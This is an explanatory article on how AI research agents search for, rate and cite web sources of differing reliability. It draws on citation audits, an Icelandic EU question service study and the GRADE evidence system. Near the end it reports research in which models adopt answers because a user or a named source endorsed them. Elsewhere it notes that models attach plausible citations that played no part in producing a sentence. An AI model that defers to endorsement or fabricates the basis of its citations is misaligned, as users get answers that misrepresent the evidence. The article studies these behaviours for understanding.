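# How AI research agents should weigh sources of different reliability

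## What a research agent does with its sources

A research agent is a large language model (LLM) that plans searches, reads web pages and writes an answer with citations, often over many steps. Anthropic, which builds such systems, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A research agent's main tools are a search engine and a program that opens pages. OpenAI, Google and other large AI companies offer these agents, mostly under the name "deep research". The pages these agents find can come from anywhere on the open web, including official records, journal articles, shops, personal blogs and content farms, which turn out cheap articles to attract advertising. The builders or the model must decide how much each page should count towards the answer.

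Research agents build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering from documents fetched for the question instead of from the model's memory alone. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a retriever that finds relevant documents and a generator, usually a language model, that writes an answer from them, often with citations in the text. The simplest form of RAG does one search and gives one answer, while an agent repeats the cycle. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) explain that what the agent gathers in one round shapes its queries in the next, and that it stops when it has enough or runs out of budget. The documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and costs one to three dollars, and that a large one uses up to about 160 queries.

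### One question, from query to citation

An agent's instructions can give some sources more influence than others before the first search runs. In ChatGPT's deep research feature, as OpenAI describes it in a guide to its older research models, a smaller model first asks the user to clarify the request and then rewrites it as a detailed brief. OpenAI's sample instructions for the rewriting step favour official sites over blogs optimised for search engines, and original papers over summaries of them. If a user asks whether a certain food supplement lowers blood pressure, a brief containing those instructions steers the agent towards a regulator's site rather than a blog.

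The model may also skip the search, so no outside page influences its answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts and let each model decide whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

If the agent does search, it has to shorten the request into a query. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, nearly 80% of the users' prompts ran to more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The details the agent omits and the words it chooses both affect the results. A query for the supplement's "benefits" will tend to bring up people who sell it, while a query for "systematic review" will tend to bring up people who have tested it. The search engine then filters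 the sources further. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's. The average prompt brought back between 14 addresses (DeepSeek) and 43 (ChatGPT), so the search has already excluded most of the web, including any good page that the engine ranked low.

The agent now chooses from a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and the publisher's name alone can sway its choice. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran 12 models on searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and looked at pairs of results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. In cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two, the median rate of picking the worse item was 68% when it came from a site the model favoured and the better item came from a site it avoided. When the sites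 were reversed, the rate was 2%. Hiding the names weakened the preference, and putting a favoured name on the same text made the model more likely to pick it. Choosing a hotel is a different task from weighing medical evidence, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but names seem likely to affect that too, for good or ill.

Next the agent opens some of the pages. OpenAI's web search tool lets the model run a search, open a page, and look for text within a page. An agent that reads only the snippet, or only the paragraph around a matching phrase, can miss a qualification later in the document. The risk is greatest with long documents. A 600-word blog post fits whole into the model's input, but a regulator's review may give its conclusion in one section and the doses and patient groups it applies to in another.

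The agent then takes notes, a job that Câmara and colleagues split among several copies of a model. Reader agents go through batches of documents and pull out the relevant passages, each with a tag that identifies its page. The tag is a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the page's address. The system can use it to find the page again, but the tag alone doesn't show who published the page. An aggregator agent merges the passages into a short report for each task, and it is supposed to drop duplicates, reconcile or point out conflicts, and discard weak evidence. The report depends heavily on what the aggregator counts as weak. Unless the reader agent also notes the publisher, the aggregator has to weigh the passages without knowing who published them. Three blog posts can also turn into "several sources report a benefit" at this stage, which makes the regulator look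 like the outlier.

The agent uses its notes to choose its next searches, so a page can influence the research in ways that the answer doesn't show. Amani and colleagues found that later queries take more and more of their words from earlier results. If the first blog the agent reads uses a seller's brand name for the active ingredient, the agent may search for that name and find more pages from the same trade.

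Last, a model writes the draft and attaches citations. Few pages get this far. Answers cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the returned addresses. When several pages support the same sentence, the model doesn't necessarily cite the best one. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded a GPT-5.4 agent answering everyday questions and found that it cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. They then kept the transcripts fixed except for swapping the order of two pages that supported the same fact, and had the model write the final answer again. The swap changed the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points in the main test and not at all in a second one. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from differences between the pages, since search engines tend to put better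 ones first. Layout had a clearer effect. Rewriting a page with headings and lists earned it about half a citation more per answer than rewriting it as plain prose with the same facts.

An answer's citations are a rough record of what influenced it. They can omit pages that shaped the answer and include pages that didn't. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in an answer matched a page that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. A match shows that the page could have supplied the claim, though the model may have known it already. *How Do LLMs Cite?* also warns that a model can write a sentence from memory and then add a plausible citation that had no part in producing it. OpenAI's tool can return the full list of addresses that the model consulted. That list is often longer than the list of citations and is a better starting point for finding out what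 shaped an answer.

### Three questions about a citation

People who ask whether a citation is "good" may be asking any of three things, and the checks for them differ.

A program can test whether a cited page exists by requesting its address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) call an address non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They then look it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, they class the address as stale, meaning that the page once existed but is gone. If the archive has no copy, they class the address as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably made it up. The archive is incomplete, so this method will class the addresses of some real pages as hallucinated.

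A sentence has citation support if the page it cites supports it. Testing this means comparing the sentence with the text of the page, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

A source's reliability depends on how often the people behind the page get similar things right. An agent can't determine this from the page's address or wording.

An invented example shows how each can fail alone. An agent correctly writes that a town's footbridge opened in 1931. In one version of the answer, it cites the town archive, whose register gives that date, but it garbles the address and the link leads to an error page, so only existence fails. In another version, the link leads to a working page of the same archive, but that page contains the 1929 building contract and doesn't mention the opening, so only support fails. In the last version, the agent cites a travel site that gives the 1931 date. The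 page exists and supports the sentence, but the site's owners copy dates from wherever they find them and get many wrong. A person who checked only the date would notice none of these faults.

Evidence from real systems suggests that the last two failures are nearly independent. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected answers from ten models and kept the 761,495 citations whose pages they could fetch, so every cited page existed. They scored how faithfully each sentence reflected its page, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the purpose of the page, such as selling or informing, fitted the purpose of the question. OpenAI's gpt-5 seldom chose unsuitable sources but often misreported what its sources said, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku did roughly the reverse. Seo and colleagues conclude that the failures are independent because 0.42%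 of citations fail on all three scores, which is the share expected by chance. That figure alone doesn't show that each pair of failures is independent. The other shares they report imply that about 6.6% of citations were both unfaithful and unsuitable, compared with the 8.3% expected by chance, so these two failures coincide slightly less often than they would if they were independent.

A builder can infer very little about the other questions from a good score on one. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) makes this explicit for its own measure of faithfulness, which compares each claim with the page the agent cited. An agent can score high on that measure while citing the wrong sources throughout.

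### What "reliable" means

A source's reliability is the probability that a statement it makes on a given kind of question is true. A reliability of 0.95 means that about 95 out of 100 such statements are true. On yes-or-no questions, a source with a reliability of 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin flip.

The definition includes the words "on a given kind of question" because a source can be reliable on one kind and unreliable on another. Seo and colleagues give the example of a personal blog, which may be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but inappropriate for a medical one. Similarly, a manufacturer's website is an excellent source for a product's weight but a doubtful one for its health benefits. A single number for a whole website is therefore an average over questions that may have little in common. How finely to divide the questions is a judgement call. Broad kinds hide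 differences that matter, while very narrow ones leave too few past statements to estimate reliability.

Other properties, such as reputation and popularity, are often used as substitutes for reliability. Reputation is what people believe about a source. It usually reflects past accuracy to some extent, but it can take years to catch up with a change of owner or staff, and a publisher's reputation in subjects it knows carries over to subjects it doesn't. Popularity is how many people visit a source. Amani and colleagues report that agents prefer to cite "more authoritative" domains, but they measure authority with the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity. YouTube ranks far above any food regulator on such a list.

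Political balance concerns which side a source takes, or whether it gives room to several. A partisan magazine may check its facts more carefully than a strictly neutral one. But political leaning does affect which facts a publisher chooses to print, and the definition of reliability above doesn't account for this because it covers only whether the printed facts are true. An agent could read only true statements, all from one camp, and still end up with a lopsided picture.

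Since reliability is a probability, a good source will sometimes be wrong. A report with 40 claims, each resting on a source with a reliability of 0.95, will contain two false ones on average. Some of these errors are bad luck, but others have causes that an agent could look for, such as the source's age. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, partly from an archive of expert-written articles that date from 2011 to 2013. When specialists reviewed the AI's answers, the only fault they flagged in the archive's articles was outdated information. An article can be reliable about the EU of 2012 and misleading about the EU of 2026, so its reliability depends on which period the question is about. Careful publishers also make mistakes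 when they write outside their field or repeat an error from somebody they trusted.

Even poor sources are often right. A blogger with a reliability of 0.7 gets seven statements in ten right, many of them probably because the question was easy. A blogger may also copy a regulator's finding word for word, which makes the statement as reliable as the regulator's. A source's rating therefore works best as a prior that the agent adjusts after looking at the particular claim.

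### The supplement case

In the supplement example, the agent has found four pages. One is a regulator's review of the evidence, with a reliability of 0.95, in which the regulator concludes that the supplement does not lower blood pressure. The other three are blogs, with a reliability of 0.7 each, whose writers say it does. These invented numbers apply only to whether a supplement has the health effect its sellers advertise, and they are assumed to be the same whether or not it does. That assumption is generous to the blogs, because a blogger who praises every supplement is right only when the supplement works, and a single number can't describe that pattern.

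All four pages exist, and each contains the statement the agent would cite it for, so checking links and comparing sentences with pages will not help the agent choose. If it counts pages, it answers yes by three to one. If it follows only the best source, it answers no, with the same confidence whether thirty blogs disagree or none do. To do better, it needs to know how much more a source rated 0.95 should count than one rated 0.7, and whether the three bloggers investigated separately or all read the same press release.

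## Choosing where to search and which pages to read

An agent can weigh only the sources it finds, so builders have to decide early where it may look. They can give it a curated collection of documents that somebody has already checked. They can restrict its searches and citations to an allowlist of domains. They can open the whole web and put preferences in the agent's instructions, such as "prefer official sources to blogs", though the model might not follow them. Or they can combine these, for example by sending the agent to the collection first and to the web only when the collection has no answer.

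A tighter limit on where an agent searches keeps out more bad pages but leaves more questions unanswered. Researchers in Iceland have measured both effects on the same questions.

### An archive against the open web

In 2026 Iceland was preparing for a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The University of Iceland planned to relaunch Evrópuvefur, the EU question service with the ageing archive, in time for the vote. Einarsson and colleagues tested the service before the launch and published the results in July. They had a model write 287 questions about the referendum debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once using only the archive, which holds about 670 relevant articles, and once searching the web freely, with instructions to prefer reputable sources.

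Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it addressed the question and whether it read well in Icelandic. They separately flagged any cited source they thought unsuitable.

The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they read (35%), although they flagged only about one in ten of the 1,088 citations in those answers. The share of answers is higher because the average answer had nearly six citations. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance.

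Coverage was much better on the web, where answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the archive. Of the 179 questions that the team reviewed in both modes, the model answered 82 only in web mode and 8 only in archive mode. In 87% of the evaluations where an archive answer failed to address the question, the model wrote that the archive lacked the information.

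When the archive did cover a question, its answers were at least as good as the web's. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% of archive answers and 85% of web answers accurate, a gap that chance could explain. They judged 87% of archive answers and 72% of web answers publishable with minor edits, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. This comparison may overstate the archive's quality, because the questions that experts had covered by 2013 could well be easier.

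It was hard to tell from the writing which answers relied on doubtful sources. Of the web answers with a flagged source, 73% read well and 90% addressed the question, compared with 83% and 93% of the other web answers. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in staying in scope and avoiding made-up content. The flagged answers did worse on all four measures, so a larger sample might show a weak link, but it is unlikely to be strong enough to serve as a warning. Reviewers called 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the rest. But the same person flagged the sources and decided whether the answer was publishable, both after looking at the sources, so an editor who read only the text might not have noticed a problem.

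Each flag is one reviewer's opinion. Only 82 of the 449 answers had two or more reviewers, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. The flag rates of the two modes also can't be compared, because the review form let reviewers flag an archive article as outdated but not as untrustworthy. They flagged a source in only 16 of 262 archive answers (6%). The study also covers a single service, in one language, on one political topic, and its reviewers' knowledge of the EU might come with some sympathy for it.

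Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar but much smaller trade-off in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave six models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and varied where the models could search. The models answered 72.3% of the answerable questions correctly with the open web and 71.4% with a current copy of Wikipedia. They correctly declined 46.5% of the unanswerable ones with the web and 50.2% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia covers far more than an archive that closed in 2013, which probably explains why the web added so little.

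### Using the archive first

The Icelandic figures also give a rough idea of what combining the archive with web search would achieve. The combination would have answered only 8 more of the 179 questions than web search alone, but the agent could answer nearly half the questions from checked articles and would need the open web only for the rest.

It is hard to know when to switch from the archive to the web. The model's own statement that the archive lacks information is an unreliable trigger, because it appeared in 70% of archive answers, while only about half of the evaluations found that the answer had failed. A service that searched the web after every such statement would often do so when the archive's answer was good enough. It would also miss the roughly one case in fifteen where the archive answer failed without any such statement, and it would not catch answers that rest on outdated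 articles.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest a simpler mixture, in which the web mode can also cite the archive. Reviewers noted several times that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page the model had chosen.

### What a list of trusted domains changed

The web mode's prompt listed nearly a hundred trusted domains. The list came from esbvaktin.is, a nonprofit fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from language models. The project rates the domains it draws on, and the service copied those rated "high confidence" into the prompt. The prompt instructed the model to prefer these domains over blogs, opinion columns and social media, and to cite parties and advocacy groups only for their own positions.

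Einarsson and colleagues tested the effect of that part of the prompt by running the 287 questions again with and without it. The share of citations that went to domains on the list rose from 12% (of 1,330) without it to 21% (of 1,183) with it. They removed the warnings about blogs and partisan sites along with the list, so the nine-point increase is the combined effect of both. A page outside the list may be excellent, so the experiment measured compliance with the prompt rather than the quality of the sources.

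If the builders had enforced the same list as an allowlist, they would have blocked about four in five of the citations the model chose. The serious losses would have included RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, which is the country's most widely used news source and the one the public rates most independent of political interests. The list does include *The Skipper*, an Irish fishing-industry paper. It also classes the website of European Movement Ireland, a group that promotes Irish ties with the EU, as a reputable news outlet, although the same prompt warns against advocacy groups. These oddities make sense in a list that grew out of one project's reading, but they would be much harder to defend in a rule about what a public service may cite.

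A list of domains also can't distinguish between the different kinds of material a single site publishes. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, also prints opinion pieces by members of the public. Every Vísir page flagged as untrustworthy was one of those pieces.

How much can the excluded pages matter? Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, give a formula for the worst case. Suppose each relevant document has a score from −1 (strongly against a claim) to +1 (strongly for it). If the agent can't reach a share ρ of the documents, and the ones it can reach average m, then the average over all of them lies between

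(1 − ρ)m − ρ and (1 − ρ)m + ρ.

With m = 0.3 and a fifth of the documents out of reach, the full average could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so the evidence is still in favour overall. With 30% out of reach, the range is −0.09 to 0.51, so the evidence could be for or against. The formula counts every document equally, so it overstates the uncertainty for a list that mainly excludes content farms. It is about right for a list that excludes good sources because its maker never came across them.

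Anthropic seems to have had more success with instructions. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that human testers noticed early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" over better sources that ranked lower in the search results. ("SEO" is search engine optimisation, which means getting a page to rank highly.) Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts "helped resolve this issue". The passage gives no figures, so the improvement might have been as modest as the Icelandic one. Anthropic's examples of better sources are academic PDFs and personal blogs, while the Icelandic prompt lists blogs among the things to avoid. Both choices may be right, since a blog's reliability depends on the subject.

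### The broadcaster that never appeared

The prompt experiment produced a quite different mix of citations from the service itself, although both used the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. In the service's 287 web answers, citations to Icelandic news leaned towards outlets with right-leaning audiences. Thirty answers cited Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, and none cited RÚV. The lean disappeared in the experiment, where Útvarp Saga got 10 citations in each version and RÚV got 50.

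The runs took place a few days apart. The experimenters also made the model return its citations as a structured list, whereas the service extracted them from the references the model wrote under its answer. They followed redirecting links to their final pages before counting, which may explain part of the shift. Whatever the cause, an audit of one setup is a poor guide to another, even one that looks almost identical.

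A count of bad sources would also miss RÚV's absence, because reviewers can flag only what an answer cites. An agent that ignored the best source on every question and cited passable ones would get a perfect score. To catch this, someone has to list in advance the sources that a good set of answers should draw on, then check how often they appear. Comparing systems can also help. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) compares the mix of news domains that different models cite, which should make it easier to notice an outlet that one model uses constantly and another never uses.

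### Which sites deployed systems cite

Most of the recent audits concern health, particularly Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that the overviews cited with the top five ordinary results for 3,611 health questions, sent to Google in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those top results. They drew more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic health systems and government health services. A program also scored the pages on six signs of credibility, such as a named expert author or a statement of funding. The overviews' pages scored lower on four of the six, but only slightly, by at most 0.19 standard deviations.

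Some of that gap may come from the number of pages. Overviews with citations cited 8.5 pages on average, so they went further down the ranking than the five results they were compared with. A comparison with the top eight or nine results would have been fairer.

The choice of comparison matters in other audits as well. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Health and wellness sites dominated the sources of both the overviews and featured snippets, the older boxes that show an extract from a single page. But the snippets linked to commercial sources more often than the overviews did. So the overviews look commercial compared with Google's ordinary results, but less so compared with its snippets.

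*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) covers 1,920 responses from Google and its Chinese counterpart Baidu in 12 countries, and found that YouTube, which Google owns, was Google's main source for health. The channels that the overviews cited most for English questions include Temple Health and UC Davis Health, which belong to university hospitals. A count of domains doesn't distinguish a hospital's video from a supplement seller's. Agnoli and colleagues left videos out of the ordinary results and couldn't retrieve some social media pages, so their figures provide little evidence about video sources.

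It is also unclear how much these sources affected the answers. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews for accuracy and completeness against checklists written by physicians. Overviews that cited more credible-looking pages scored barely higher when credibility was judged by one set of signs, and slightly lower when it was judged by the other. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Google's model may be answering largely from its training and adding links afterwards, in which case these audits mainly describe the pages readers are sent to.

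*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) found that telling two agents what to focus on did not detectably change the sources they cited. In October 2026, the agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth, some to resilience, and some to neither. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 runs in all. The only detectable difference between versions was in the wording of one agent's searches.

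The difference between the two agents was far larger. The one built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra cited about 7 sources per report, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The one built on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 cited about 35 sources per report, and pairs of its reports shared only 5% of their sources on average. The agents also had different tools and settings, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

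Sharma and Suchdev used only six runs per version and corrected strictly for having run 46 tests, so they could have missed a modest effect. The agents also weren't asked for a particular kind of source. "Growth" and "resilience" describe the subject of a request, and company filings are equally useful for both. Users who care where the evidence comes from should probably say so explicitly, though the Icelandic experiment suggests that even this will only partly work.

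### Tracing a report back to its origin

Many web pages report what somebody else found, and the agent can often do better by going to the original. In 15 of the 77 written comments on flagged web pages in the Icelandic study, reviewers complained that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. One cited news item was a loose translation of another writer's article, and another was a story a reporter had made out of a Facebook post. A third page summarised an argument only to attack it, and the reviewer wanted a source that set the argument out properly.

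To trace a claim, the agent starts from the source the page gives for it, such as a link, a name or the title of a study. It follows the link or searches for the most distinctive detail, often an exact figure. If the next page also credits someone else, the agent repeats the step until it reaches the people who ran the trial, passed the law or spoke the words. It then compares the original with the page where it found the claim, which may have omitted a margin of error or applied a finding about patients over 60 to everybody. If the two agree, the agent cites the original and records which pages led there, since those pages share one origin and shouldn't count as separate evidence. If the agent instead reaches a page that gives no basis for the claim, it should note that too.

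None of this works unless the agent opens pages. In Sharma and Suchdev's runs, the OpenAI agent opened the companies' filings and searched inside them for items such as capital expenditures. The Anthropic agent had a tool for fetching pages but never used it, and wrote its reports, including all their citations, from the contents of the search results.

A primary source is the one closest to the facts, but it isn't always the most reliable. In the supplement example, a regulator's review is a secondary source, because it summarises trials that other people ran. An agent that traced the review back to a single trial would replace a careful summary of all the evidence with one piece of it. The agent should trace the blogs back to their sources but rely on the review, checking individual trials only if something in it looks wrong. A primary source can also have an interest in what it reports.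 A company's filing, for example, is a better guide to last year's revenue than to next year's.

How an answer uses a source also matters. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a page that an answer relied on for facts, then accepted the same page in another answer that used it to show what people were arguing about.

### When to stop

*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test of exhaustive searching, describes knowing when to stop as perhaps the most critical skill for such tasks. Agents can stop too early or too late. Anthropic's early agents kept "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources", according to a passage Willison quotes. Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, make up to 19 searches per question. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search and stopped improving after about seven.

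Extra searching also made o4-mini more likely to answer questions that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search and found that search raised correct answers to answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct refusals of unanswerable questions fell only slightly for eight of the models, from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, but fell from 60.8% to 27.5% for the ninth, the small model Hermes3-3B. Correct refusals probably fell partly because few people write pages explaining that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

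Training can encourage unnecessary searching. *SAAS* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded only for correct final answers, with no penalty for useless searches. By the end of training, the measured share of unneeded searching had risen to about 50%.

Other agents stop searching too soon. *HALT* (2026) tests a small agent on questions that require several linked facts. Depending on the question set, the agent stopped in 51% to 79% of cases before its documents covered everything the question asked for. A second model judged the coverage and may have missed some evidence, so the true share could be lower.

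*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) proposes a rule based on how many new documents each search brings in. The agent continues while its searches keep finding new documents. When they find few or none for several rounds and the queries have begun to resemble each other, a controller prompts the agent to try a different approach. The run ends when the search is exhausted, but the controller favors another prompt if parts of the question are still not covered. The rule takes little compute, but it would count ten blogs repeating one press release as ten new documents, even though they add no new evidence. Counting new original sources would be better, and an agent that traces its sources has the information to do it.

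A long search can still be one-sided. Xiao and colleagues gave two open models 200 questions from medical reviews and changed only the order in which the candidate studies appeared. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score of the studies the agent read shifted by 0.24, depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. With a public research agent on 36 debate questions, the shift was 0.58 after two documents. By the fourth search, 64% of the paired runs used different queries because the agent had read different material.

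Xiao and colleagues then separated the effect of which documents the agent chose from the effect of when it stopped. The first was fairly consistent when they repeated a question, while the second was close to random. Giving the agent more time would therefore not reliably fix a lopsided selection. They offer a statistical correction, but it requires a complete list of the candidate documents and the probability that the agent would pick each one, and nobody has either for the open web.

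An agent can deliberately search for opposing evidence before it stops. For the supplement question, that means at least one search for trials that found no effect and one for trials that found some. If neither search leads to an original source the agent hasn't already seen, and the regulator's review covers the dose and the kind of patient the user asked about, ten more searches will mostly return more blogs.

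## Giving each source a first rating

After choosing its pages, an agent needs a prior rating for each source, which is an estimate of the source's reliability made before examining the particular claim. Builders can supply these ratings, for example from a published rating list. If they don't, the model relies on what it learned about publishers in training.

### Signals of accuracy and signals of status

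The best signal is a record of checked statements on the same subject, because it shows how often the source has been right. Few sources have one. A polling firm does, since anyone can compare its forecasts with the election results, but nobody has checked a health blogger's last 200 claims. For most sources the agent has to use indirect signals, which are supported more by reasoning about how errors arise than by measurements.

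Access to the facts is probably the most useful criterion for a first rating. The people who ran a trial or keep a register can make mistakes, but someone who only read about their work can repeat those mistakes and add new ones. Editorial checks help if somebody other than the writer can stop or change the text. These checks vary within a single site, as with the Icelandic news site whose flagged pages were all opinion pieces by members of the public.

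A source's incentives tend to push its errors in one direction. In the supplement example, suppose a seller's blog would praise the product with probability 0.98 if it lowers blood pressure and 0.95 if it doesn't, and would otherwise admit that it doesn't work. The likelihood ratio of the praise, meaning how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. An admission is stronger evidence, because it has probability 0.05 if the claim is false and 0.02 if it is true, a ratio of 2.5 against the claim. Drug trials can have a similar bias, since those that the manufacturer pays for report favourable results more often than independent ones do. The agent should therefore record what a source stands to gain as well as its rating.

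A page's date is easy to check and matters most for subjects that change, such as EU rules. An agent should check whether a study has been retracted before citing it, because a retraction is strong evidence against the paper. A publisher's corrections are harder to interpret. Frequent corrections may mean careless reporters or honest editors, but a news site that has published daily for ten years without a correction has almost certainly left errors uncorrected.

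The type of publisher, such as a regulator, newspaper or personal blog, roughly summarizes all these signals. It is a natural starting point when the agent knows nothing else about the source, but the agent should give it less weight as it learns more. For example, a statistician who blogs about a trial they ran has better access to the facts than most newspapers do.

Follower counts, circulation, age, academic titles and polished design mainly show status. They may correlate with accuracy, since a source that is often wrong can lose readers, but a source can also gain readers by being entertaining. Technical language can also make a source seem better than it is. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) cites research in which non-experts thought more highly of studies that contained a meaningless equation. Even sensible-looking signs can be poor guides to accuracy, as Agnoli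 and colleagues found when they compared the credibility of cited pages with the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews.

### How GRADE moves a rating up or down

Medicine has a well-developed system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), for combining a first rating with a look at the particular evidence. People who write reviews and clinical guidelines use it to rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can give high certainty about blood pressure and low certainty about strokes.

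The type of study sets the starting level. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which record what happens to people without assigning treatments, usually start at low. Reviewers then take off one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, in any of five areas:

- flaws in how the researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with each other
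- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. They can therefore give a high rating to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no experiment has assigned people to smoke.

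Suppose the regulator's review of the supplement covers eight randomised trials. The evidence starts with a high rating. The trials are small, and their combined result is compatible with both no effect and a useful one, so the rating drops to moderate. All the patients were under 50 with normal blood pressure, while the user is 70 and has high blood pressure, so the rating drops again to low. The regulator is as trustworthy as before, but the agent should now write that the evidence is weak instead of repeating a firm no.

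An agent could rate web pages similarly. A page would start at the usual level for its type, drop if the writer gives no basis for the claim or profits from it, and rise if the writer links to data that the agent can check. The agent must not count the same fault twice. If blogs start low because they have no editor, a particular blog shouldn't drop further for lacking one. GRADE also only ranks its levels and doesn't convert "low" into a probability such as 0.7. Even trained reviewers disagree about which problems are serious, and a model applying the same scheme would probably be inconsistent too.

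### Which sources models favour by default

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how 13 open models rank types of source without being given reliability ratings. To isolate the effect of the source, they used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. They changed one fact about each, such as a birth date or a headquarters, and showed a model both versions as plain tables. One table might be attributed to an invented town's civil registry and the other to a made-up social media user. The model then had to choose which version was right.

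Their preference measure is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. Suppose a model gives a birth year of 1961 a probability of 0.55 when it sees no sources. If the probability rises to 0.80 when the registry gives 1961 and a social media user gives the other year, the preference for the registry is 0.25. The subtraction removes any preference the model already has for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position, and averaged over 7,440 pairs.

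Government came first in the combined ranking, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers, both signs of status. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Although the models had no way to tell which table was right, nine of them gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability below 13%.

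In a related test with real names, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) showed 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source names, and asked which was better. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) name won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

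Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will pick. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini, it seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but in practice it gave more weight to higher follower counts. Schuster and colleagues found that stated and actual preferences were opposite in 38 of the 195 cases they compared. The way a source is described also affects a model's preferences. Several models treated a source's age in years differently from the year of its founding, and GPT-4.1-Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name but 53% when it was identified by its X handle.

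Most of these models are small or old, but newer ones also respond to where a claim comes from. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a source endorsed one of the answers. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%.

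The models differed greatly in how often they adopted an endorsed answer. Sonnet 5 adopted an answer 98% of the time when a credible source endorsed it and 78% when the user did. The figures for Opus 5 were 27% and 21%. The endorsed answer was right for half the questions in that comparison, so a model that always followed the source would do no better than one that never did. Still, a builder who swaps one model for the other would get an agent that gives quite different weight to the same page.

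### When repetition outweighs the source

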